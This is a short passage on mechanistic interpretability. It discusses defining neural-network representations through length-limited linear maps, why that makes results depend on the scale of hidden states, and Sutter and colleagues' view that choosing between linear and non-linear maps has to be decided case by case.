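Another option is to limit how much a linear map can stretch the hidden states. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations through linear maps that never increase a vector's length. This prevents a map from relying on tiny differences, as the map that recovers $x_1$ has to do. But it also makes the result depend on the scale of the hidden states. If they are all shrunk, a map has to stretch them more to produce the same output, which can exceed the limit.

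Linear maps are a reasonable first choice, partly because the next layer usually begins with a matrix multiplication. But later layers can extract information that one matrix can't, so non-linear variables remain possible. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with reason to expect a linear representation can search only linear maps. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled rule for doing so.
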